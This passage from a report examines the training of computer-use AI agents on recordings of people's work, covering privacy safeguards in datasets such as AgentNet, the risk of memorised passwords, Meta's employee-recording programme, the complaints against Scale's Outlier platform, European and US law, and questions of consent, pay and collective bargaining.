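Deleting the original logs would therefore not delete what the model had learned about each student. The dataset replaced student identities with hashed codes, but anyone who could connect a code to a student could use the embedding to estimate that student's habits. The researchers also worked out from comments in the code that a few accounts belonged to whole classrooms. Most language models have no separate embedding for each person, so extracting a profile from them would be harder.

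### What each safeguard misses

Wang and colleagues used several safeguards to keep private information out of the AgentNet recordings, which people made on their own computers to train OpenCUA. Contributors signed a consent form that prohibited recording private information. Nothing left their computers until they chose to upload it, and they could first review the video, the actions and the accessibility tree. The researchers then checked each task, GPT-4o checked it again, and the team rejected tasks that contained private information.

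A recorder can be limited to approved programs. This keeps out a banking site, but the recorder can still capture a client's complaint in an approved email program. The AgentNet dataset used its list of applications and websites mainly to make the tasks varied, and it covers WhatsApp, Gmail and Slack. Only the contributors agreed to the recording, not the people who had written to them.

On-device filters can remove private material before it leaves the computer. The filter built by Shaikh and colleagues is meant to work this way, although in their study it ran on the research team's servers. It retrieves stored information about the person's habits, then identifies what kind of information is involved, whom it concerns and who would receive it. In the email test, participants reviewed 180 statements and flagged 7 as violating their privacy, including some that named friends. The share of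 private material that the filter missed is unknown, because the study doesn't report how much it blocked. In the screen test, the filter also treated sensitive topics as acceptable to save because one participant had discussed them with other people.

Reviewing a recording before upload lets contributors catch things they forgot about while recording. People quickly get used to a recorder, and two of the five people in the screen test sometimes forgot it was running. But a careful review takes time, and AgentNet's contributors recorded about ten tasks an hour, which left about six minutes to perform and check each one. The recorder also saved the code of web pages, which can contain text that isn't visible in the video.

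The later check by GPT-4o had different gaps. It used written descriptions of the screen and the actions, so it could miss a message that the descriptions left out. It also raised false alarms, for example when a password field was visible but empty. Wang and colleagues do not report how often it missed something private. The privacy check also meant sharing the descriptions with another company, OpenAI.

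Edwards, Hart and Shrestha masked names and student numbers in both the final programs and the deleted text. Watching replays of all six million keystrokes and other events would have taken more than 400 hours, and anything pasted and immediately deleted would have been visible for only a quarter of a second. Instead, two researchers read the text with ordinary English words, digits and punctuation removed. In about 10 of the 4,430 submissions, they found problems that an automatic search had missed, including misspelled names and Zoom links.

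This method suits names, but it hides other private information from the reviewers. The shortened text would omit a phone number, and it would also omit a sentence such as "I was in hospital last week", because that consists of ordinary words. Edwards and colleagues targeted only information that directly identifies a student, and they left the typing rhythm in the data. They promise to correct the published files if anyone finds more identifying information, but they can't correct copies already downloaded.

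**Aggregation.** Another approach is to make people's records less distinct. Under a standard called k-anonymity, each person's identifying details must match those of at least $k-1$ others. *An Approach to Improve k-Anonymization Practices in Educational Data Mining* describes the two main ways to do this, removing part of a value and rounding values into broader categories. This works for a table of ages and grades but poorly for process imitation, because the model has to learn from particular sequences of steps, and a long sequence is nearly always unique. Averaging several people's recordings would not produce a sequence the model could imitate.

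Privacy was also easier to protect in AgentNet than in recordings of ordinary work, because the contributors chose short tasks to demonstrate and could avoid private ones. Someone who records a whole working day may capture a colleague's message about an illness, since they can't control when it arrives.

### Can a trained model repeat a secret?

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, so a secret that gets past the safeguards could reappear in a model's output. Process imitation adds to this risk because it trains the model to predict a worker's actions, which can include typing a password.

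Suppose a password consists of ten random letters and digits. If the model considers all 62 possible characters equally likely each time, the password adds

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{62}\right)^{10} = 10\log 62 \approx 41$$

to the loss, compared with about 0.7 for a step to which the model gives a probability of 0.5. The model can reduce this loss only by memorising the password. A single appearance in a large dataset may have little effect, but people type the same password again and again.

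A developer could exclude such steps from the loss, as OpenCUA does with mistakes, but would first have to recognise that they contain secrets. Text that only appears on the screen is less of a risk, because a model like OpenCUA reads screenshots without learning to reproduce them. But the model does learn to write the synthesised reasoning in its training data, which includes descriptions of the screen. If a description quotes a colleague's message, the model learns to produce that message too.

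No published test appears to measure how often models trained on process records repeat secrets from them. Shaikh and colleagues confirmed that none of their system's statements contained a credit card number, phone number or address word for word. This is mildly reassuring about written profiles, but the system's models had not trained on the participants' data. A direct test would plant invented passwords in some recordings, vary how often each one appears, and check whether the trained model types them when it reaches a login page.

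### From training data to judging or replacing workers

Surveillance is the systematic monitoring of people by someone who can use the results to influence or control them. Recording work to train a model doesn't have to be surveillance if nobody with power over the workers can see who did what, but the recordings become a tool of surveillance once a manager can look up a worker's recordings by name.

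Data collected for one purpose is easy to use for others. The larger of the two datasets that Edwards, Hart and Shrestha published contains logs from 505 students. The researchers first collected it to find out whether short practice exercises led students to put less effort into their weekly projects. Their research group later used it to study what time of day students worked, how they paused, and which typing patterns predicted their results. The study of pauses, *Pausing While Programming* (Shrestha, Leinonen and colleagues, 2022), found that students who paused more often tended to do worse in the course.

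An employer could use the same kind of finding to rank staff by how often they pause. That would be unfair to many of them, because a tendency across a group is weak evidence about one person, who may be thinking, helping a colleague or coping with an illness. The students had some protection against such uses, since their instructors couldn't see the logs or find out who was taking part. An employer that records its own staff would have to create similar protections.

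Logs can also expose misconduct that nobody was looking for. The researchers mention a student who committed blatant plagiarism while being logged, apparently having forgotten about the recorder. But a log can also protect a student wrongly accused of copying, who can replay it to show how they wrote the program.

Until recently, the time it took to watch replays limited how closely anyone could examine a person's work. Language models remove much of that limit. In a study of automated feedback, Edwards and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 15 histories of students' programming. It produced an acceptable summary of each, taking about 30 seconds per response. "Acceptable" meant that the summary described the student's process, not that it assessed the student fairly. The feedback was meant to help students improve, but a manager could ask for a performance review instead.

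A company can replace a worker with an agent without using any personal information about the worker. Suppose it records an accountant closing the monthly books, then removes the accountant's name, typing rhythm and messages. The recording still shows how to close the books, which is the part a developer wants. In *Work2Skill*, a single demonstration was enough to produce instructions that an agent could follow. The safeguards in this section can make it harder to judge the accountant, but they don't stop the company from giving the accountant's work to an agent.

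## Who agrees to being recorded, and on what terms

The accountant would be protected by having a say in whether to allow the recording, what the company may do with it, and what the accountant gets in return. The people whose work appears in existing process records have had very different amounts of say.

| People | Example | What they agreed to | How they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Meta's US staff | At first, nothing beyond having the job | At first, they couldn't on a work laptop |
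| Paid contractors | Contributors to AgentNet | Recording certain tasks for pay | Turn down the work |
| Volunteers | Users of p(doom)'s *crowd code* | Sharing their coding sessions | Don't opt in |
| Software users | Users of the code editor Cursor | Terms of service | Change a setting, if they know about it |
| People in public videos | Presenters of YouTube tutorials | Letting people watch | Take the video down before someone copies it |

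Agreement is least meaningful in the bottom two rows. In 2025, Cursor's privacy terms let the company train on the editor actions of individual users who had not turned on Privacy Mode. Many people never open the settings, so leaving a setting unchanged is weak evidence of agreement. Probably few of the people in FDM-1's 11 million hours of video expected a model to work out which keys they pressed.

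Contractors know they are selling recordings of their work, but they are paid little for them. AgentNet's contributors received at most about $1.45 per task, or roughly $15 an hour, based on the total cost reported in *Watch and Learn*.

An employer can also ask for volunteers, as GitHub did when it recorded staff to train its edit-prediction model. Meta at first gave its employees no choice about being recorded.

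### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record how they used their work computers. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on a list of work apps and websites, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers*. Meta told staff they could help just by doing their daily work.

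Meta said it wanted to train agents to use software as people do. Its models still had trouble with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and the company said they needed real examples. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* recalls that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI research, complained in 2024 that there was no ready supply of good data for agents. Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that produces training data, and Meta has since bought 49% of it.

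Meta promised to use the recordings only for training, to keep them out of performance reviews, and to protect sensitive content. But a spokesperson did not explain what the recorder would leave out, according to heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*. When employees raised concerns about health and financial information, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that the recorder could run in Gmail and that it might be best not to check personal email at work. He also said employees could not opt out on a work laptop. The programme did not cover Meta's staff in Europe.

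Two days after news of the programme broke, Meta announced that it would lay off about 10% of its workforce, some 8,000 people. Employees had an obvious reason to connect the two, because Bosworth had written of a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. A week later, Mark Zuckerberg told staff that AI models learn from watching really smart people do things, according to leaked audio that Common Dreams quotes. He also assured them that no human was watching what they did on their computers.

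The layoffs took place on May 20. The night before, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, quotes a later Reuters investigation into a plan to shrink many of Meta's teams by 60% as AI took over much of their work. So the employees were right that Meta hoped to replace many of them with AI. But the plan doesn't show that Meta expected the recordings in particular to make this possible, and MCI was too new to have caused the May cuts.

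Opposition grew quickly. *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* demanded that the company stop collecting employees' computer-use data for AI training. It also complained that staff had asked for a completed privacy review and nobody had produced one, although Bosworth had told them the project had passed. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that on May 12, employees in at least five US offices put up flyers asking colleagues to sign. The flyers called the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" (*Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*, The Next Web, 2026). More than 1,800 people eventually signed the petition.

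In June, Meta let staff pause the recorder for up to 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to opt out altogether (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*). Someone can pause the recorder before opening a bank statement, but not before a colleague's message that arrives without warning.

On June 18, Meta discovered that employees could open databases of the recordings that they should not have had access to, and its first fix failed, according to Outlook Business. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that an engineer warned colleagues on June 22 that anyone at Meta could open the databases, and that the company paused the programme. The exposed material included private conversations. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, which does not rule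 out that someone did.

The programme was still suspended in September. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta said it had not cancelled MCI but that participation would be optional if the programme returned. In late October, Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found no newer announcement.

Accounts conflict on whether Meta ever trained a model on the data. Quartz (2026) describes the recordings as going into Meta's training pipeline. Business Standard writes that Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained models on it. Token Runner takes no position because the accounts contradict each other.

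The best clue comes from an interview with Bosworth, described in Business Insider's *Meta paused AI training on employee keystrokes*. He blamed the leak on a researcher who was working with the data "downstream" and put a transformed version of it in the wrong place. So someone at Meta had begun to process the recordings. But researchers also transform data to inspect it, remove private details and build tests, so this doesn't show whether Meta trained a model on it. Meta also hasn't published any results showing whether two months of its employees' work improved an agent.

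### Outlier's freelancers and crowd code's volunteers

In principle, freelancers can refuse work more easily than employees can. Scale AI relies on freelancers for Outlier, a platform where more than 900,000 people write prompts, rank AI answers and do similar tasks for customers such as Meta, OpenAI and Google.

On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) argues that Scale's tracking and identity checks violate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

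According to the complaints, Scale AI's Outlier platform uses up to 19 trackers to monitor people while they work and records their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) reports that the research collective DiPLab found the resulting file could be used to reconstruct a video of the whole session. Freelancers also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to another company, Persona, sometimes repeatedly and without explanation. The alleged trackers include ones from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, according to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). The complaints also allege that Scale AI left requests for personal data unanswered, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*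 (2026).

Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no regulator had found wrongdoing by early November.

Customers pay for the finished prompts and rankings. It isn't clear whether anyone trains a model on the session recordings, which may be used only to check that people are working. If so, Outlier would be an example of the surveillance Meta promised to avoid. European law applies to the tracking either way, and Scale's defence depends on how much a freelancer's agreement counts when refusing means losing the work.

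Programmers can decline to take part in *crowd code* without losing anything. Its recorder shares their sessions only if they opt in, and they can press a button to remove actions they have just recorded, such as pasting in a password. p(doom) releases the resulting dataset under an open licence, so contributors can use it too. Meta's employees had no comparable access to a model built from their work.

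This design is much better for the person being recorded, but it has gaps. A programmer who records a day at work may share an employer's code or a colleague's comments, and neither of them has opted in. The removal button only helps people who notice the problem in time. After release, the open licence makes it practically impossible to recall every copy. It also lets any company use the recordings, including one that wants to replace programmers. The method has produced little data so far, since the first dataset came from 25 people.

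### What European law requires

The GDPR requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, and consent is only one of six. People must give consent freely and be able to withdraw it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says employers can't rely on consent for most uses of staff data, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing.

The board allows for exceptions. In its example, a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere, with no penalty. A recording programme could work the same way if anyone could decline and managers never learned who had. Meta's promise to make MCI optional is a step in this direction. But employees who recently saw 8,000 colleagues lose their jobs might wonder whether refusing would count against them.

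An employer could instead claim that the recording is necessary for the employment contract. This works for bank details, which a company needs to pay wages, but not for recordings made to train a model, because an accountant can close the books without them.

The most plausible ground is legitimate interests. An employer that relies on it has to show three things:

1. It has a lawful and specific purpose.
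2. It needs this data for the purpose and has no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. The interests and rights of the people affected don't outweigh its own.

The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that developing an AI model can be a legitimate interest. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this into the GDPR, while keeping a balancing test. Meta could therefore probably show that its purpose is legitimate. It would be harder to show that the recording is necessary, because GitHub got useful recordings from volunteers and OpenCUA's developers got theirs from paid contributors. Meta could reply that its engineers are better examples than the people it could hire, which seems to be Zuckerberg's view, but it would still have to explain why it couldn't ask those engineers to volunteer.

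Another obstacle is that recordings can capture other people's data. A message about a colleague's hospital appointment, for example, contains health information. The GDPR protects this more strictly than ordinary personal data, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify using it.

The French regulator, the CNIL, applied this reasoning in December 2024, when it fined a property company €40,000 over software that took regular screenshots of some employees' computers and counted periods of 3 to 15 minutes without typing or mouse movement as inactivity. The company could deduct unexplained inactivity from wages. The CNIL objected that people also work away from the keyboard, for example in meetings, and that screenshots can capture private emails and passwords. The fine also covered constant video and sound recording of the staff.

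That company was measuring working time, not training a model, so the decision doesn't directly settle a case like Meta's. The objection to counting pauses would not apply to a recorder that doesn't count them. But a screenshot captures the same private email whatever the employer's purpose.

National law can add to these requirements. According to heise, the law professor Valerio De Stefano thinks that recording like Meta's may violate the GDPR, and that German law permits keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. Italy generally requires a union agreement or official permission for equipment that could monitor employees remotely.

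In many European countries, employees elect works councils to represent them. A German employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if they can't agree. The courts consider what the technology can do, so an employer would still need agreement even if it promised, as Meta did, not to use recordings in performance reviews. French employers have to consult the equivalent body but don't need its approval. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024 that an agreement with a works council can't waive the GDPR's requirements.

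Freelancers usually have no works council, but the EU's platform work directive gives them some of the same protection. It bars digital labour platforms from using automated systems to process private conversations or data about a person's emotional state, and from collecting data when the person isn't working or offering to work. Platforms also have to explain their automated monitoring. These rules cover self-employed people as well as employees. The directive's preamble goes further than the GDPR and says platforms should not rely on consent at all, because the people working for them often can't refuse.

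That weakens Scale's defence if the directive applies to Outlier. But the complaints rest on the GDPR, because they predate the December 2, 2026 deadline for EU countries to put the directive into national law. The GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, and because Scale has no base there, each national regulator can act separately.

### The weaker US rules

Meta could launch its programme in the United States because the law there requires much less of employers. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor quoted by heise, says there is no federal limit on worker surveillance. A 1986 law restricts the interception of electronic communications, but its exceptions, including one for consent, leave employers much freedom on their own equipment.

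New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. California, where Meta has its headquarters, gives employees of large companies the right to know what personal data the company collects and, with many exceptions, to have it deleted. None of these laws gives employees a general right to refuse monitoring.

US labour law protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union, and that can include signing a petition. But it gives them no equivalent of a German works council's veto. In February 2025, the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this law, withdrew a 2022 memo that proposed limits on intrusive monitoring.

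### Does the employer own the way the work was done?

Many employers would say that the law is right not to restrict them, because the work is theirs. This argument holds only if the employer owns what employees produce, if that includes a record of how they produced it, and if the owner of a record may train a model on it.

Employers usually own the finished work. Under US copyright law, a program that an employee writes as part of the job belongs to the company, and EU law has a similar rule for software. Freelancers normally own what they make unless the contract transfers the rights.

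But a process record contains more than the work, so the company may own the video file without owning everything a model could learn from it. The recording of the averaging function includes the colleague's message and the programmer's typing rhythm, which nobody hired the programmer to produce. It also shows skill the programmer may have brought from earlier jobs. US copyright does not cover methods, and courts generally treat an employee's general skill and experience as the employee's own. For example, an accountant who changes jobs can keep the habit of checking totals twice, though not the client list.

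Owning a file also doesn't give the owner a right to use it for any purpose. A hospital owns its patient records but can't sell them to an advertiser. In Europe, data protection rules apply no matter who owns the recording, so an employer can't legally justify using it by ownership alone. In the US, the employer's legal position is much stronger.

Employers can make a better argument that doesn't depend on ownership. Companies have always learned from their staff by asking them to write manuals, train new colleagues and explain their work before they leave. Most people accept this as part of the job, and an employer could argue that training a model should be no different.

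Recording differs from writing a manual because the writer chooses what to include, while a recorder captures everything. It also differs from training a new colleague in scale, since a colleague can take over one job but a company can run thousands of copies of an agent. Platformer compares MCI to Taylorism, the practice of timing factory workers' movements so that managers could standardise the work and give it to cheaper workers. The comparison also supports employers, since Taylorism was legal and much of it made goods cheaper. Still, people who agreed to a salary before such agents existed were not negotiating pay for helping to build one. An accountant's employer has a reasonable claim to the closed books and to instructions for closing them, but not to recording everything the accountant does or using the recordings for any purpose it later thinks of.

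### Is it wrong even if people agree?

Some critics would object even if every employee signed a consent form. In their view, recording people to automate their jobs makes them contribute to their own harm, and their agreement doesn't make that acceptable.

How much a recording contributes to the harm depends on how it is used. Instructions written from the accountant's recording could lead quite directly to an agent that closes the same company's books. But developers of a general model may use thousands of people's recordings, so leaving out one person would hardly matter. Recent agents also learn a good deal from their own practice. The critics' case is therefore strongest when a company records its own specialists to automate their particular jobs.

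Losing a job to an agent is also worse for some people than for others. It can be a disaster for someone with a mortgage and no other skills, but a minor event for someone about to retire. A doctor near retirement might be glad to record decades of diagnostic skill so that more patients could benefit. Forbidding this for the doctor's own good would be hard to defend, so such recordings are not always wrong.

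But the doctor's case is easy because the doctor is free to refuse and few others stand to lose. An employee who signs to avoid dismissal isn't free in the same way. Even freely given consent covers only the person who gives it, while an agent trained on the recordings can replace people who were never asked.

Suppose a developer needs recordings from at least 100 of the 1,000 accountants in a region to train an AI agent. It offers $2,000 to each accountant who takes part. If it gets them, the agent will cost each of the 1,000 accountants $20,000 in lost wages. The table shows how one accountant fares, depending on what the others do.

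| Other accountants who agree | This accountant agrees | This accountant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 98 or fewer | +$2,000 | $0 |
| Exactly 99 | −$18,000 | $0 |
| 100 or more | −$18,000 | −$20,000 |

The accountant is $2,000 better off agreeing, unless exactly 99 others agree. Most people would therefore sign voluntarily, and all of them would end up worse off than if everyone had refused. If exactly 100 sign, the developer pays $200,000 in total for the recordings, and accountants lose $20 million as a result.

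The example shows that we can't tell from individual consent whether the people in a profession are better off, which is the critics' strongest point. It also suggests that more pay, or a way for people to decide together, might help. It doesn't show that automating the work is wrong, because the invented numbers leave out the accountants' clients, who might save more than $20 million.

### Pay, bargaining and control of the data

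Pay can make a bad deal fair, but only if it reflects more than the time spent recording. Measured against a wage of $50 an hour, the accountants' $2,000 would be generous for a day's work but far too little for a lost career. Token Runner cites typical rates of $20 to $200 an hour for people who train AI systems, most of whom write tasks and grade answers. It also quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that these jobs are few compared with the number of people AI will replace. The work can also end suddenly. In September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 of the people training its models.

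A share of the revenue from the agent would be fairer in principle, but nobody can reliably measure what one recording added to a model. A severance fund, retraining or a guaranteed period of employment would be easier to run, and could also cover colleagues who were never recorded. None of this would make up for the harm to someone whose private messages were exposed to the whole company, so compensation can't replace limits on what the recorder captures.

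Higher pay is also hard to win alone. In the example, no single accountant can demand $20,000, because the developer can turn to someone else. If all 1,000 negotiate together, the developer has to offer at least $20 million in total or do without the recordings. It will pay if the agent is worth that much to it, so collective bargaining tests the agent's value to the developer in a way that 1,000 separate consent forms don't.

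One precedent is the contract that American video game performers won in 2025, which requires their consent for digital replicas and lets them suspend that consent during a strike. Those performers had a strong union, though, and a replica depends on a particular person's voice or movements. An individual accountant has less leverage, because a developer that wants to automate bookkeeping can record almost any competent accountant.

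Without a union contract, Meta's employees won the 30-minute pause and a limited opt-out after weeks of protest. The State of AI reports that Meta also reversed a separate decision that had moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a unit that writes problems for its models, and let them choose whether to stay. But the recording stopped only after a data leak, and Meta can decide by itself whether to start again. A works council or a union contract could make the terms binding.

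People who are recorded could also keep control of the recordings. An association of accountants could hold its members' recordings and license them for certain uses, such as training an agent that checks the books but doesn't replace the person who closes them. It could charge for access and refuse to renew a licence if a developer broke the terms. This would give contributors more control than *crowd code*'s open licence does, but would make the data less useful for public research. The association would have to keep the files on its own computers and let developers train there, since a developer with its own copy could ignore an expired licence.

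Such an association's bargaining power would depend on how much the developer needs its data. The developer can also buy recordings from accountants elsewhere, use the thousands of bookkeeping tutorials already online, or have agents practise on invented accounts. The association would have the most bargaining power over work that is hard to see from outside and hard to check automatically, such as deciding whether an unusual payment is a mistake or a fraud.
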